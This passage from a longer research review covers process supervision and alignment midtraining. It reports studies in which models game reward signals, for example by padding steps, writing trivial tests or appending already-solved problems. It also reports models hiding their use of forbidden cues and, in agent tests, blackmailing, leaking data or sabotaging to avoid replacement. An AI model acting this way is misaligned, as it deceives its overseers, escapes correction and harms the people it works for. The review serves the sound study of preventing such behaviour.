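The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but with process supervision, far fewer of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. A developer who checked only final answers would have missed most of this difference. The figures in the last column are noisy because raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The 12.4%, for example, would be 2.1% if both raters had to object to a solution and 22.8% if one objection were enough.

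One result complicates the contrast. The outcome reward models learned only from final answers, yet their scores agreed more closely with human step labels than with the outcome labels used to train them. Perhaps the easiest way to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer is to look for mistakes in it. When Uesato and colleagues used such a reward model in reinforcement learning instead of checking the final answer directly, only 5.5% of solutions with right answers contained a wrong step. They caution that this may be peculiar to the data set.

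OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used about 80 times as many step labels as the earlier GSM8K study, which had 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. Its data set, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a harder collection than GSM8K. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. Process supervision clearly beat outcome supervision on final answers, which it had not done in the earlier study, and the process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative set of test problems. The researchers tried to show labellers convincing wrong solutions, because labels on obvious errors were less useful for training the reward model. Labelling was too expensive for them to test such choices at full scale.

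Both studies are out of date as measures of what models can do, but they still show that whether step feedback helps depends on how hard the problems are and on whether one counts wrong answers or wrong reasoning.

### Cheaper step labels

Researchers have since found ways to label steps without people. A common method samples many continuations from a partial solution and, as *MM-PRM* (2025) explains, treats a step as reliable if continuations from it often reach the right answer. This takes a lot of computation, and someone still has to supply the right answers.

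Sampling also brings back the weakness of outcome supervision. In the egg problem, nearly every continuation from "4 eggs per tray" would reach 12, so the method would label the faulty first step as correct. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that suggest this matters. The scores are from ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there isn't one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5 out of 100, while the same base model trained on labels from Math-Shepherd, an early sampling method, scored 28.9. The two models were close on school problems, at 68.2 and 62.5, but scored 44.3 and 7.7 on the hardest set.

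Repeated checking can replace reference answers in labeling the steps of a solution. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a language model check each solution 16 times and took the majority verdict on each step. With eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, this meant about a million checks. A reward model trained on the resulting labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks. Giving the checker the right answer lowered the score slightly, to 66.4. Knowing the answer, the checker tended to pass flawed steps when the final answer was right and reject sound ones when it was wrong, which is the error that step labels are meant to avoid.

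Fan and colleagues' own method uses no step labels. A model reads a solution, checks each step in writing, and gives a verdict on the whole solution. Its reward depends only on whether that verdict is right. After a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on 3,200 solutions labeled right or wrong, its ProcessBench score rose from 60.3 to 85.2.

Their explanation is that a model often has to find the wrong step to reach the right verdict. They express this as a lower bound on how much the written check reveals about the steps:

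I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(error) − H(D | Y, R).

Z is the written check, Y the true step labels, D whether the solution is right, and R what the model can tell from a first reading. I is information and H is uncertainty, both in bits. Suppose half the solutions are right and a first reading doesn't help the model tell which, so H(D | R) is 1 bit. If 10% of the verdicts are wrong, H(error) is 0.47 bits. If the step labels fully determine whether the solution is right, the last term is zero, and the check must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps.

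Suppose that long solutions are usually wrong, so that length alone predicts the right verdict 90% of the time. H(D | R) then drops to 0.47 and the guarantee no longer holds, because the model can do equally well by looking at length. An unnoticed proxy in the training solutions can therefore undermine this method just as it undermines ordinary outcome supervision. Solutions like the one about eggs also cause a problem, because a check that finds the faulty step and concludes that the answer is wrong receives no reward.

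For mathematical proofs, *LeanPRM* (2026) bases step labels on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Outside mathematics, there is usually no such checker.

### How models game step rewards

A process reward model makes mistakes, and a model trained against it can learn to exploit them. More steps also mean more rewards, so the way training combines the scores can cause problems even if each score is reasonable.

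Rahman and colleagues saw both padding and its opposite. One of their rewards was

0.4 · (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 · (overall verdict),

where the verdict was 1 or 0. A failed solution with one wrong step out of three earns 0.27. If the model splits the other two steps into 19 trivial ones, it earns 0.38 for the same failed solution. During training, models did learn to break simple operations into far too many steps. A different reward gave each correct step 1/K in a solution of K steps. Models then put the whole solution into one step, which earned 1 if the reward model accepted it.

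In another, cruder trick, models finished their answers with an unrelated problem that they had already solved, and the reward model graded that problem instead. Training rewards were perfect while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Rules that allowed only one answer, with nothing after it, prevented this.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, observed reward gaming in agents that edit film trailers. The agents inspected footage and used editing tools over dozens of turns. Training rewarded them for both a language model's score on each turn and a score for the finished work. At first, the step reward encouraged useful habits such as looking at more of the footage. Later, the agents kept gathering evidence until they ran out of budget. Their step rewards continued to rise, but they failed to finish 44.1% of their tasks, compared with 0.3% for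 agents trained on outcomes alone.

### Scoring by the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame much of the gaming on the usual practice of adding up rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each step gets credit for its own reward and all the rewards that follow. They instead give the worst step's score to that step and every step before it, and give later steps nothing.

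Suppose a solution has three planning steps that each score 0.8, a calculation that scores 0.5 and a wrong conclusion that scores −0.9. Leaving aside discounting and the baseline that training normally subtracts, the credit is:

| Step | Score | Credit from adding | Credit from the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0.8 | 2.0 | −0.9 |
| Plan 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| Plan 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
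| Calculation | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Wrong conclusion | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Adding the scores makes planning more likely and calculating less likely, even though the solution as a whole failed. Cheng and colleagues' models learned to produce plans without ever solving the problem. Training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five maths benchmarks was around 30, below the 39.5 the model had before training. With worst-step scoring, the same 7-billion-parameter model reached 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 it reached when trained on final answers.

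Worst-step scoring stops padding because adding a step can never raise the lowest step score. But removing a step can never lower it, so the safest solution is a very short one. In every experiment that relied on the process reward model alone, gaming eventually returned, at about training step 270 in the run that Cheng and colleagues describe. The models wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model gave these empty replies high scores because it scored each step using only the text up to that point, whether or not anything followed.

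Adding some outcome supervision gave the best results. When a tenth of the 8,000 training problems had known answers, the model reached 53.3 and training stayed stable. But this combination failed in one run with a different model and double the process reward. Long, repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Fading out the step reward

Zhao and colleagues instead phased out the step reward during training. They kept it at full weight for the first 20 of 50 updates, reduced it to zero over the next ten, and then trained on outcomes alone. The scores below run from 0 to 1. Fine Cut, the longest kind of task, involves adding sound and transitions, and Content Selection involves choosing which shots to use.

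| | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed step reward | Faded step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per task | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Tasks cut off unfinished | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Score: all tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Score: Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Score: Content Selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |

Fading the reward kept most of the early benefit and avoided most of the gaming. Nearly all the improvement over outcome supervision came from Fine Cut. On these long tasks, the same attempt often contains both good and bad turns, and a single score at the end doesn't distinguish them. On the shorter tasks, outcome supervision alone did about as well.

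The researchers chose when to fade the reward after seeing outcome scores fall in the run with a fixed reward. Designers who want to do the same need an outcome score they trust, because without one they would see only the step reward rising.

### When step rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged

Step rewards don't have to distort behaviour. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state exactly when they don't. For each point h that a task can reach, let A_step(h) be the set of actions that allow the highest total step reward from there on, and A_out(h) the set that allow the best final outcome. Every policy that is best under the step rewards is also best for the outcome if and only if

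A_step(h) ⊆ A_out(h) for every h.

The condition concerns total future reward, not the score of any single step, so a low-scoring step can still be the best choice if it leads to higher-scoring ones. The condition fails if two actions are equally good under the step rewards but one leads to a worse outcome, because the step rewards don't discourage the worse action.

One way to meet the condition is potential-based shaping. Designers choose a function Φ that estimates how promising a partial solution is, and add to the outcome reward

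Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step).

When these terms are summed over a whole solution, they cancel to the final value of Φ minus its starting value. If Φ is zero for every finished solution, this total is the same whatever the model does, so the extra reward can guide learning along the way but cannot change which complete solution is best. A padded step that makes no progress earns zero. An agent that gathers useful evidence is rewarded for it only once, and loses that reward when it finishes.

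Wu and colleagues tested the idea in a game simple enough to solve exactly, where an agent pays for clues and then guesses a hidden target. Agents trained on the outcome behaved most like the optimal player, while those rewarded only for immediate progress behaved most like a player who looks one clue ahead. Potential-based shaping kept agents close to the optimal player, even with some error added to the individual rewards.

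The researchers then varied how much credit each action received for later progress, from none (0) to full (1). The agents' behaviour switched from short-sighted to near-optimal between 0.5 and 0.7, the same range where the reward began to favour the optimal action in most test situations. The contrast between outcome rewards and immediate-progress rewards also appeared in a small language model that read descriptions of the tools. But the errors in the shaped reward cancelled out, and the researchers wrote the scoring rules by hand, so the experiments don't show that a learned reward model would meet the condition.

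The condition also takes the outcome reward as the standard. If the best way to earn that reward is to game it, step rewards that satisfy the condition will preserve the gaming. Designers who distrust the outcome reward may therefore want to violate the condition.

### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) does this using a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through two or more steps that would not have earned it separately. For example, an early step might weaken the test that a later step has to pass. People may not recognize such a plan as bad, particularly if the model is better at the task than they are.

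In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action a_i taken in situation s_i is chosen to maximize

r(s_i, a_i) + E[ Σ_{j>i} γ^(j−i) · r(s_j, a_j) ],

where r is the reward, γ is a discount on later rewards and E is an average over what might happen next. An early action can therefore be reinforced because of a reward that arrives many steps later, whether or not anyone understands the connection.

MONA drops the sum over later rewards and maximizes

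r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action leads to. The model can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the resulting incentives. A model has a control incentive over some quantity if it could score better by controlling that quantity directly. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a model choosing action a_i has control incentives over the current situation, the current reward, and every later situation and reward. Under MONA, it has these incentives only over the current situation, the immediate reward and the current approval. Later rewards do not appear in the objective, so the model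 gains nothing by setting up a future hack. It could still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

### The test-writing experiment

In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, and another language model gave it a reward between 0 and 1 for how valid and correct they were. It then wrote the program and received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how many of its own tests the program passed. It also received small penalties for writing too few tests or overly long code. The reward did not require the tests to cover the problem well.

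Suppose thorough tests earn 0.9 and the program then passes 60% of them, for a total of 1.5. Trivial tests are also correct, so they earn the same 0.9, but the program passes them all, for a total of 1.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the trivial tests an advantage of 0.4. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.9 either way, so training does not favor the trivial tests.

The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds, using identical rewards. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to write simple tests, some with the same correct output every time. They then wrote programs that passed these tests without solving the problem. These models earned more measured reward than the MONA models but did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. The MONA models also tried trivial tests during training but didn't learn to rely on them.

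MONA produced this improvement without new examples, a better reward or anyone noticing the hack, whereas most of the other remedies depend on someone identifying the proxy or a case that exposes it. The setting was artificial in one respect, because the researchers instructed the model, which was already good at programming, to write incorrect solutions at the start so that it had room to improve.

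### Why approval must not depend on results

A second experiment shows what happens when the approval does use outcomes. A model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the summary. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote summaries whose tone hinted at nationality. For applicants with the same finances, the summary was favourable if the applicant was Welsh and doubtful if the applicant was English. MONA models scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to their results.

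The researchers then replaced the overseer's forecast with a simulated result. A frozen copy of the model completed each task, and they used its success as the approval for the rewritten summary. The hints about nationality returned because they helped the frozen copy decide.

This rules out the sampling method for labelling steps, because it scores a step by the outcomes of its continuations. Designers who want MONA's protection need judgements of the steps themselves, either from people or from a model that judges each step before seeing what follows.

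### What MONA costs and what it misses

MONA steers a model away from plans that the overseer doesn't understand, including good ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. A MONA model can still outperform its overseer, because recognizing a good plan is easier than coming up with one. But it will almost always get a lower measured reward than a model trained in the ordinary way.

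Poor forecasts further reduce MONA's performance. In a small grid game, an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, but could earn more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. With accurate forecasts, the MONA agent behaved as intended. When the forecasts were noisier, the agent had to optimize over several steps at once to do the task well, and optimizing over more steps made it more likely to block the camera. The researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended improving monitoring first.

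MONA also doesn't prevent gaming that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected output. This program would earn full reward within the second step, so MONA would reinforce it. Flattering the user in a single reply is another example. The designers' main defence is to make the steps small enough to judge accurately, but this becomes harder as a model gets more capable and can do more in one step.

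MONA removes an incentive to learn multi-step hacks during training, but a model might have picked up the tendency elsewhere. The theorem describes the incentives in the training objective and doesn't guarantee what any particular model will do.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Process supervision scores the steps a model writes, which may not be the steps that produced its answer. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) claims a safety advantage for the method because it trains models to produce reasoning that people endorse, but a model can do that and still reach its answer in some other way. In Mishra and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment, the written reasoning often reached the right number, and the model then chose option A anyway. The mismatch was visible there, but when the reasoning and the answer agree, it is harder to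 tell whether the written steps produced the answer.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, built a case of this kind by giving Llama 3.1 8B a maths problem and a "math book" that contained the solution, and telling it not to use the solution. Having the solution available raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, but the share of answers in which the model admitted using it rose by only 1.6 points. When a reward model picked the best of 16 answers, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The reward model scored correct answers higher and admissions of rule-breaking lower, so the highest scores went to answers that used the solution without mentioning it.

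The text doesn't show whether the model relied on the solutions, so a better judge of the text wouldn't solve this. Ferreira and colleagues got that evidence by replacing the relevant solution in the prompt with the solution to an unrelated problem and running the model again. If the answer changed, the solution had probably influenced it, so they added a sentence to the original answer saying that the model had used the solutions. The reward model then scored the answer with that sentence included. This method only gives the reward model better information, whereas an attribution penalty would act directly on the model's reliance.

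They tried two rules for adding the admission. Under the simple rule, they added it whenever the answer changed. Under the stricter rule, they added it only when the cue favoured the original answer and not the new one. In a second test, a model chose a pronoun for a worker after being told not to rely on stereotypes about the worker's profession. The table gives the percentage of answers that appeared to depend on the forbidden cue without an admission. "Single" means the model's most likely answer, and "majority" means a vote among 16 answers.

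| Training | Math book: single | Math book: majority | Pronouns: single | Pronouns: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| Ordinary reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Reward model with simple rule | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Reward model with stricter rule | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

Training with the ordinary reward model increased hidden reliance on the cue in both tests. The added evidence more than reversed the increase for pronouns. For the math book, the simple rule didn't help, and the stricter one helped only a little. This is likely in part because a model's answer to a hard math problem can change for many reasons besides the missing solution, so the simple rule often adds the admission where it doesn't belong. The stricter rule avoids some of these errors, but it requires knowing the right answer.

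Penalizing suspicious reasoning can hide it without changing the behaviour. Tests that edit the prompt are harder to evade because they depend on the model's answers rather than its explanations. But designers can run these tests only for cues they already suspect and can cleanly remove.

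## Training on the reasons behind the examples

Process supervision judges a model's reasons after the model has written them down. Developers can also supply reasons in advance, by adding an explanation to each training example or by training the model on documents about what the examples should teach. This approach adds data, as counterfactual training does, but the new data don't have to include any distinguishing cases. Like a direct constraint, it is meant to influence what the model relies on, but it has no penalty to enforce this.

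Designers have to state the intended goal in words, which is often easier than building a case that isolates it. Some AI companies have already written such statements. OpenAI's model spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave.

### One set of cheese preferences, two values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on synthetic documents that discuss its spec. This stage comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text, and before fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour.

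Their simplest experiment used chat transcripts that expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. The transcripts fit a general preference for affordable things, a preference for American things, or a taste for those particular cheeses. The researchers wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by American values. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same transcripts. The affordability model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the fine-tuning data were identical, the difference came from the documents.

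Li and colleagues found that models trained on the documents about American values but not the cheese transcripts showed those values less strongly than models trained on both. This suggests that the two kinds of data work together, and that the documents don't just make a model more pro-American regardless of what it learns from the cheese examples.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked this on six models. For each value, they measured how strongly a model expressed it after four kinds of training and calculated

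(documents and cheese) − (cheese only) − (documents only) + (neither).

Suppose the documents alone add 10 points, the cheese examples alone add 5, and the two together add 15. The interaction, meaning the gain beyond the sum of the separate gains, is zero, so there is no sign that the documents changed what the model learned from the examples. Of the twelve interactions measured, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. In Llama the interaction was 16 points for American values, with no clear effect for affordability. In Mistral Nemo it was 20 points for affordability and about 1 for American values. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the data and ran each condition only once, but their results suggest that the cheese effect is real in some models but does not occur reliably across models.

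### From chat examples to agent tests

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. In their tests, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. The model then has a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data or putting an employee in danger.

The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations with a single question and answer, unlike the long agent tests. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned other models on examples with written reasoning but without the documents. The table gives the average rate of misconduct and the rates Baines and colleagues measured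 when they retested the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Tested again | Qwen3-32B | Tested again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same examples | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The documents made a large difference on Qwen2.5 and a smaller one on Qwen3, where the examples had already removed most of the misconduct. Neither documents nor examples alone worked nearly as well as the two combined. Training on documents and then on examples without written reasoning also did better than training only on examples with reasoning. This could help developers who want to keep a model's reasoning informative by not training on it directly.

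The documents also reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. To reach a given level of performance, Qwen2.5 needed about 1/40 as much fine-tuning data with the documents as without them. Qwen3 needed about 1/60 as much when the examples had no written reasoning and 1/10 as much when they did. These ratios count only the fine-tuning data, not the documents.

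Once Qwen3 was trained on enough examples containing written reasoning, the documents no longer gave an advantage, because misconduct was close to zero with or without them. A harder test might still show a difference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result could also mean that midtraining adds little once a model has had extensive training on reasoning.

### Bare rules, more rules and explained rules

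A designer with a fixed set of rules can improve the spec by explaining the rules or by adding detail. Li and colleagues compared these options using three specs with the same five core rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third expanded the rules into many subrules to match the second in length. They used the same amounts of document and fine-tuning data for all three.

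Both longer specs reduced misconduct in the agent tests. They differed more in how often they prevented "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with many subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Explanations might help by excluding unintended readings of a rule. Suppose a rule forbids sharing confidential files, and a model facing replacement argues that it is allowed to leak one because the leak would protect the company. The rule could plausibly have an unwritten exception for leaks that help. If the spec explains that the company doesn't want any single agent deciding which secrets to release, that exception no longer fits the rule. A subrule could also rule out the exception, but only if someone thought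 of the case.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found much less benefit. They compared rules given without a reason, rules the model should follow because its constitution assigned them, and rules derived from a value. The choice of version made little difference to misconduct, honesty or ability, before or after further training that rewarded breaking the rules. They trained only one model on each version, so they could have missed a modest effect. Their value-based version derived rules such as honesty from loyalty to one country, and a reason more closely connected to each rule might work better. For now, the evidence that explaining the rules works better comes mainly from Li and colleagues' two Qwen models.

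### Putting the reasons in the examples

Anthropic has also tried adding reasons to the examples themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average in Kutasov and colleagues' tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing.

The researchers first generated new scenarios very similar to the tests and kept about 10,000 responses in which Claude resisted the temptation to misbehave. Training on these responses lowered misconduct only to 15%.

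They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt and removed those instructions before training. The most effective instructions told Claude to acknowledge uncertainty, act openly and work within established rules. Claude declined to misbehave in both sets of examples, but it discussed its ethics and values more often in the new set. Training on the new set cut misconduct to about 3%.

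One refusal from the original set leaves the main reason for refusing unclear. An AI that assesses damage to fishing boats has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It analyses at length how unsafe the rival is and what a coming test will mean for its own goals, then refuses in one sentence, citing both its integrity and unpredictable risks. A model that avoids sabotage mainly because it might go wrong could give the same refusal.

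The most efficient data looked much less like the tests. In these conversations, the user faces the ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much automatic defences should do without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold, explains why people should make that decision, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
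|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that discuss values | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of such refusals | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice conversations matched the best result with about 1/28 as much data. Much of their value came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow the relevant part of the constitution more closely. Without this step, misconduct was 19%. The rewriting could have improved both the advice and the reasons for it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. Claude's separate internal reasoning was turned off for all these data sets, so the reasons were part of the answer the user would see.

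### Why the test score improved more than the audit

The gains from training on scenarios like the tests did not carry over to a wider automated audit. This is probably because the scenarios all had much the same structure, with a strong goal, a forbidden shortcut and an AI that had to act. A model can fit them by learning to recognize this structure and refuse, which is a proxy for the judgement Anthropic wanted. The proxy works as well as that judgement on a test with the same structure, but doesn't help with misconduct that arises in other ways.

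That proxy doesn't fit the advice conversations, because Claude isn't the one facing temptation and so has no bait to refuse. A concern for honesty or human oversight fits both settings, which probably explains why the model trained on advice also had the best overall misconduct score on an older version of the audit.

Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on test-like scenarios. The two models differ in other ways too, so this isn't a clean comparison.

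Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team adapted both Anthropic methods to Gemini 3 Flash in 2026. Training on chat examples brought mild to significant improvements on all four of the team's safety tests, which covered situations unlike the training data. Training on documents helped on most of the tests, but the team spent many weeks getting midtraining to work, and early attempts badly damaged the model's abilities.

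The team also found that carefully written examples can introduce a new proxy. It wanted to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example was reasonable by itself, but nearly all of them ended with the model asking for clarification, so the model learned to ask even about "What is 1+1?" The data needed some clear questions as distinguishing cases.

### Documents about the constitution

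Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A story can include a character's reasons for a decision as well as the decision. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, but training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The researchers suspect that a model falls back on expectations from pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation, and that it learned from science fiction to expect AIs to misbehave. In one test, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Training on better stories about AIs might change those expectations.

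The improvement persisted when a smaller Claude model underwent reinforcement learning in environments designed to make it less harmful, and its alignment scores kept improving during that training. The gains also added to those from other methods, including the environments with unused tools.

### OpenAI's negative result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports much weaker effects. The experiment used news articles, stories, lectures and similar texts from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026). In these texts, an AI faces a choice and behaves either well or badly, with some explanation of why it rejected the alternative.

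Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. When documents about good behaviour made up about 1% of the training text, the models chose the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions 9% of the time, compared with 45% without the documents. After further training on chat examples and preference pairs, and with a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 9% with the documents and 34% without them.

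OpenAI took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, and trained one copy on 340 million tokens about good behaviour and another on the same amount about bad behaviour. A third copy received neither set. OpenAI then gave all three reasoning training on mathematics, coding and similar questions, without any safety training.

On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller, and smaller again on questions slightly further from the documents. In more varied chat tests, the copies trained on documents about good and bad behaviour usually scored similarly, and at least as high as the copy without documents. On a test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad behaviour scored higher than the one trained on good behaviour. Average scores on agent tests did not differ significantly. OpenAI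 suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic for the model, however the AIs in them behaved.

### What differs between the studies

The studies combined different documents with different later training.

| Documents | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of a spec | Examples that follow the spec | Much less misconduct by agents |
| Discussion of a constitution, with stories | Chat examples, then reinforcement learning against harmful behaviour | Less blackmail, and the gain persisted |
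| Scenarios of AIs behaving well | Chat examples and preference pairs, some about safety | Fewer misaligned multiple-choice answers |
| The same scenarios | Reasoning training without safety data | Little effect beyond similar questions |

The amount of text probably doesn't explain the results by itself. OpenAI used 340 million tokens, about as many as Anthropic's largest set and eight times as many as Li and colleagues used.

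A more likely explanation is that OpenAI's later training contained no examples for the documents to explain. In the cheese experiment, the documents helped determine which value the model learned from a set of preferences. Mathematics and coding problems teach a model little about blackmail or deception, whatever documents came before. OpenAI left out safety training to measure the effect of the documents alone. In Li and colleagues' agent tests, the documents alone also did much worse than the combination. OpenAI lists specs and demonstrations of reasoning about them among the kinds of data it has yet to try.

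The results also conflict less on the test the studies share. OpenAI's chat tests included a version of the blackmail scenario, and it was one of the few where documents about good behaviour clearly did better than documents about bad behaviour. Li and colleagues and Anthropic relied heavily on such scenarios, so they might also have found weaker effects on a broader set of tests.

The type of later training matters as well. Baines and colleagues built a game in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules. The proxy goal was to choose the cheapest crew, which in the ambiguous training cases was also the crew the charter called for. After ordinary fine-tuning on these cases, a Gemma model first trained on the charter documents followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control model. After reinforcement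 learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also erase the effect of training on documents. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to show more concern for animals. Models trained on documents scored 77% on their test, while models trained on question-and-answer examples scored 40%. After 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning, both scored about 52%. The initial comparison was uneven because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers.

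### Reciting the reasons and acting on them

A model can know the reasons in its documents without following them. In Baines and colleagues' voyage game, a model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 ambiguous examples, followed the charter in 90% of distinguishing cases. When the researchers replaced 164 (2%) of the examples with cases that favoured the cheapest crew, it followed the charter 13% of the time. The two versions were almost the same in conversation, where both could recite the charter and said they preferred following rules to making a profit.

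The two-weight model shows how so few examples could outweigh so many documents. Suppose that documents about the intended goal change the weight penalty so that it pulls the weights towards a = 1, b = 0 instead of towards zero. If λ is the strength of the penalty and p is the share of training examples in which the label follows the proxy, the prediction on the distinguishing case is

(λ/2 − p) / (λ/2 + p).

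When p is zero, the prediction is 1 for any positive λ, so even a very weak pull breaks the tie completely. With 2% conflicting examples, the prediction falls to 0.43 if λ is 0.1, and to −0.60, which favors the proxy, if λ is 0.01. A success on ambiguous data, like the one with the cheeses, is therefore weak evidence of how well the effect would hold up with a few conflicting examples.

The same sensitivity can help when the documents are wrong. A model trained on documents about maximizing profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on ambiguous examples, but 46% of the time when 2% of the examples favoured the charter.

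Training on the documents gave more protection in the agent tests. When Baines and colleagues made 2% of Qwen2.5's fine-tuning examples contradict the spec, misconduct rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model that had not trained on the documents. With 20% contradictory examples, misconduct reached 67%, about the same as before any of the added training. Qwen3 was less sensitive and reached its original rate only when 80% of the examples were contradictory.

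Training on documents about a rule is also a weak substitute for fine-tuning on examples of it. In another version of the voyage game, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. The documents covered all seven, and raised use of the two rules without examples from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed the two rules in use with general descriptions of them.

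Kutasov and colleagues found a closer link between knowledge and behaviour. Their experimental models that recalled the constitution better also answered open questions better and blackmailed less. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, which suggests that they had learned some of the constitution as facts about a character called Claude without fully adopting that character. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Google DeepMind's early models also learned to list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. A developer who tests only recall could therefore conclude too early that the training has worked.

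A model can cite the right principles in its written reasoning and still take the wrong action. After reinforcement learning in the voyage game, a model trained on the charter often used the charter's concepts to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting its exact words, and then chose the cheapest one anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

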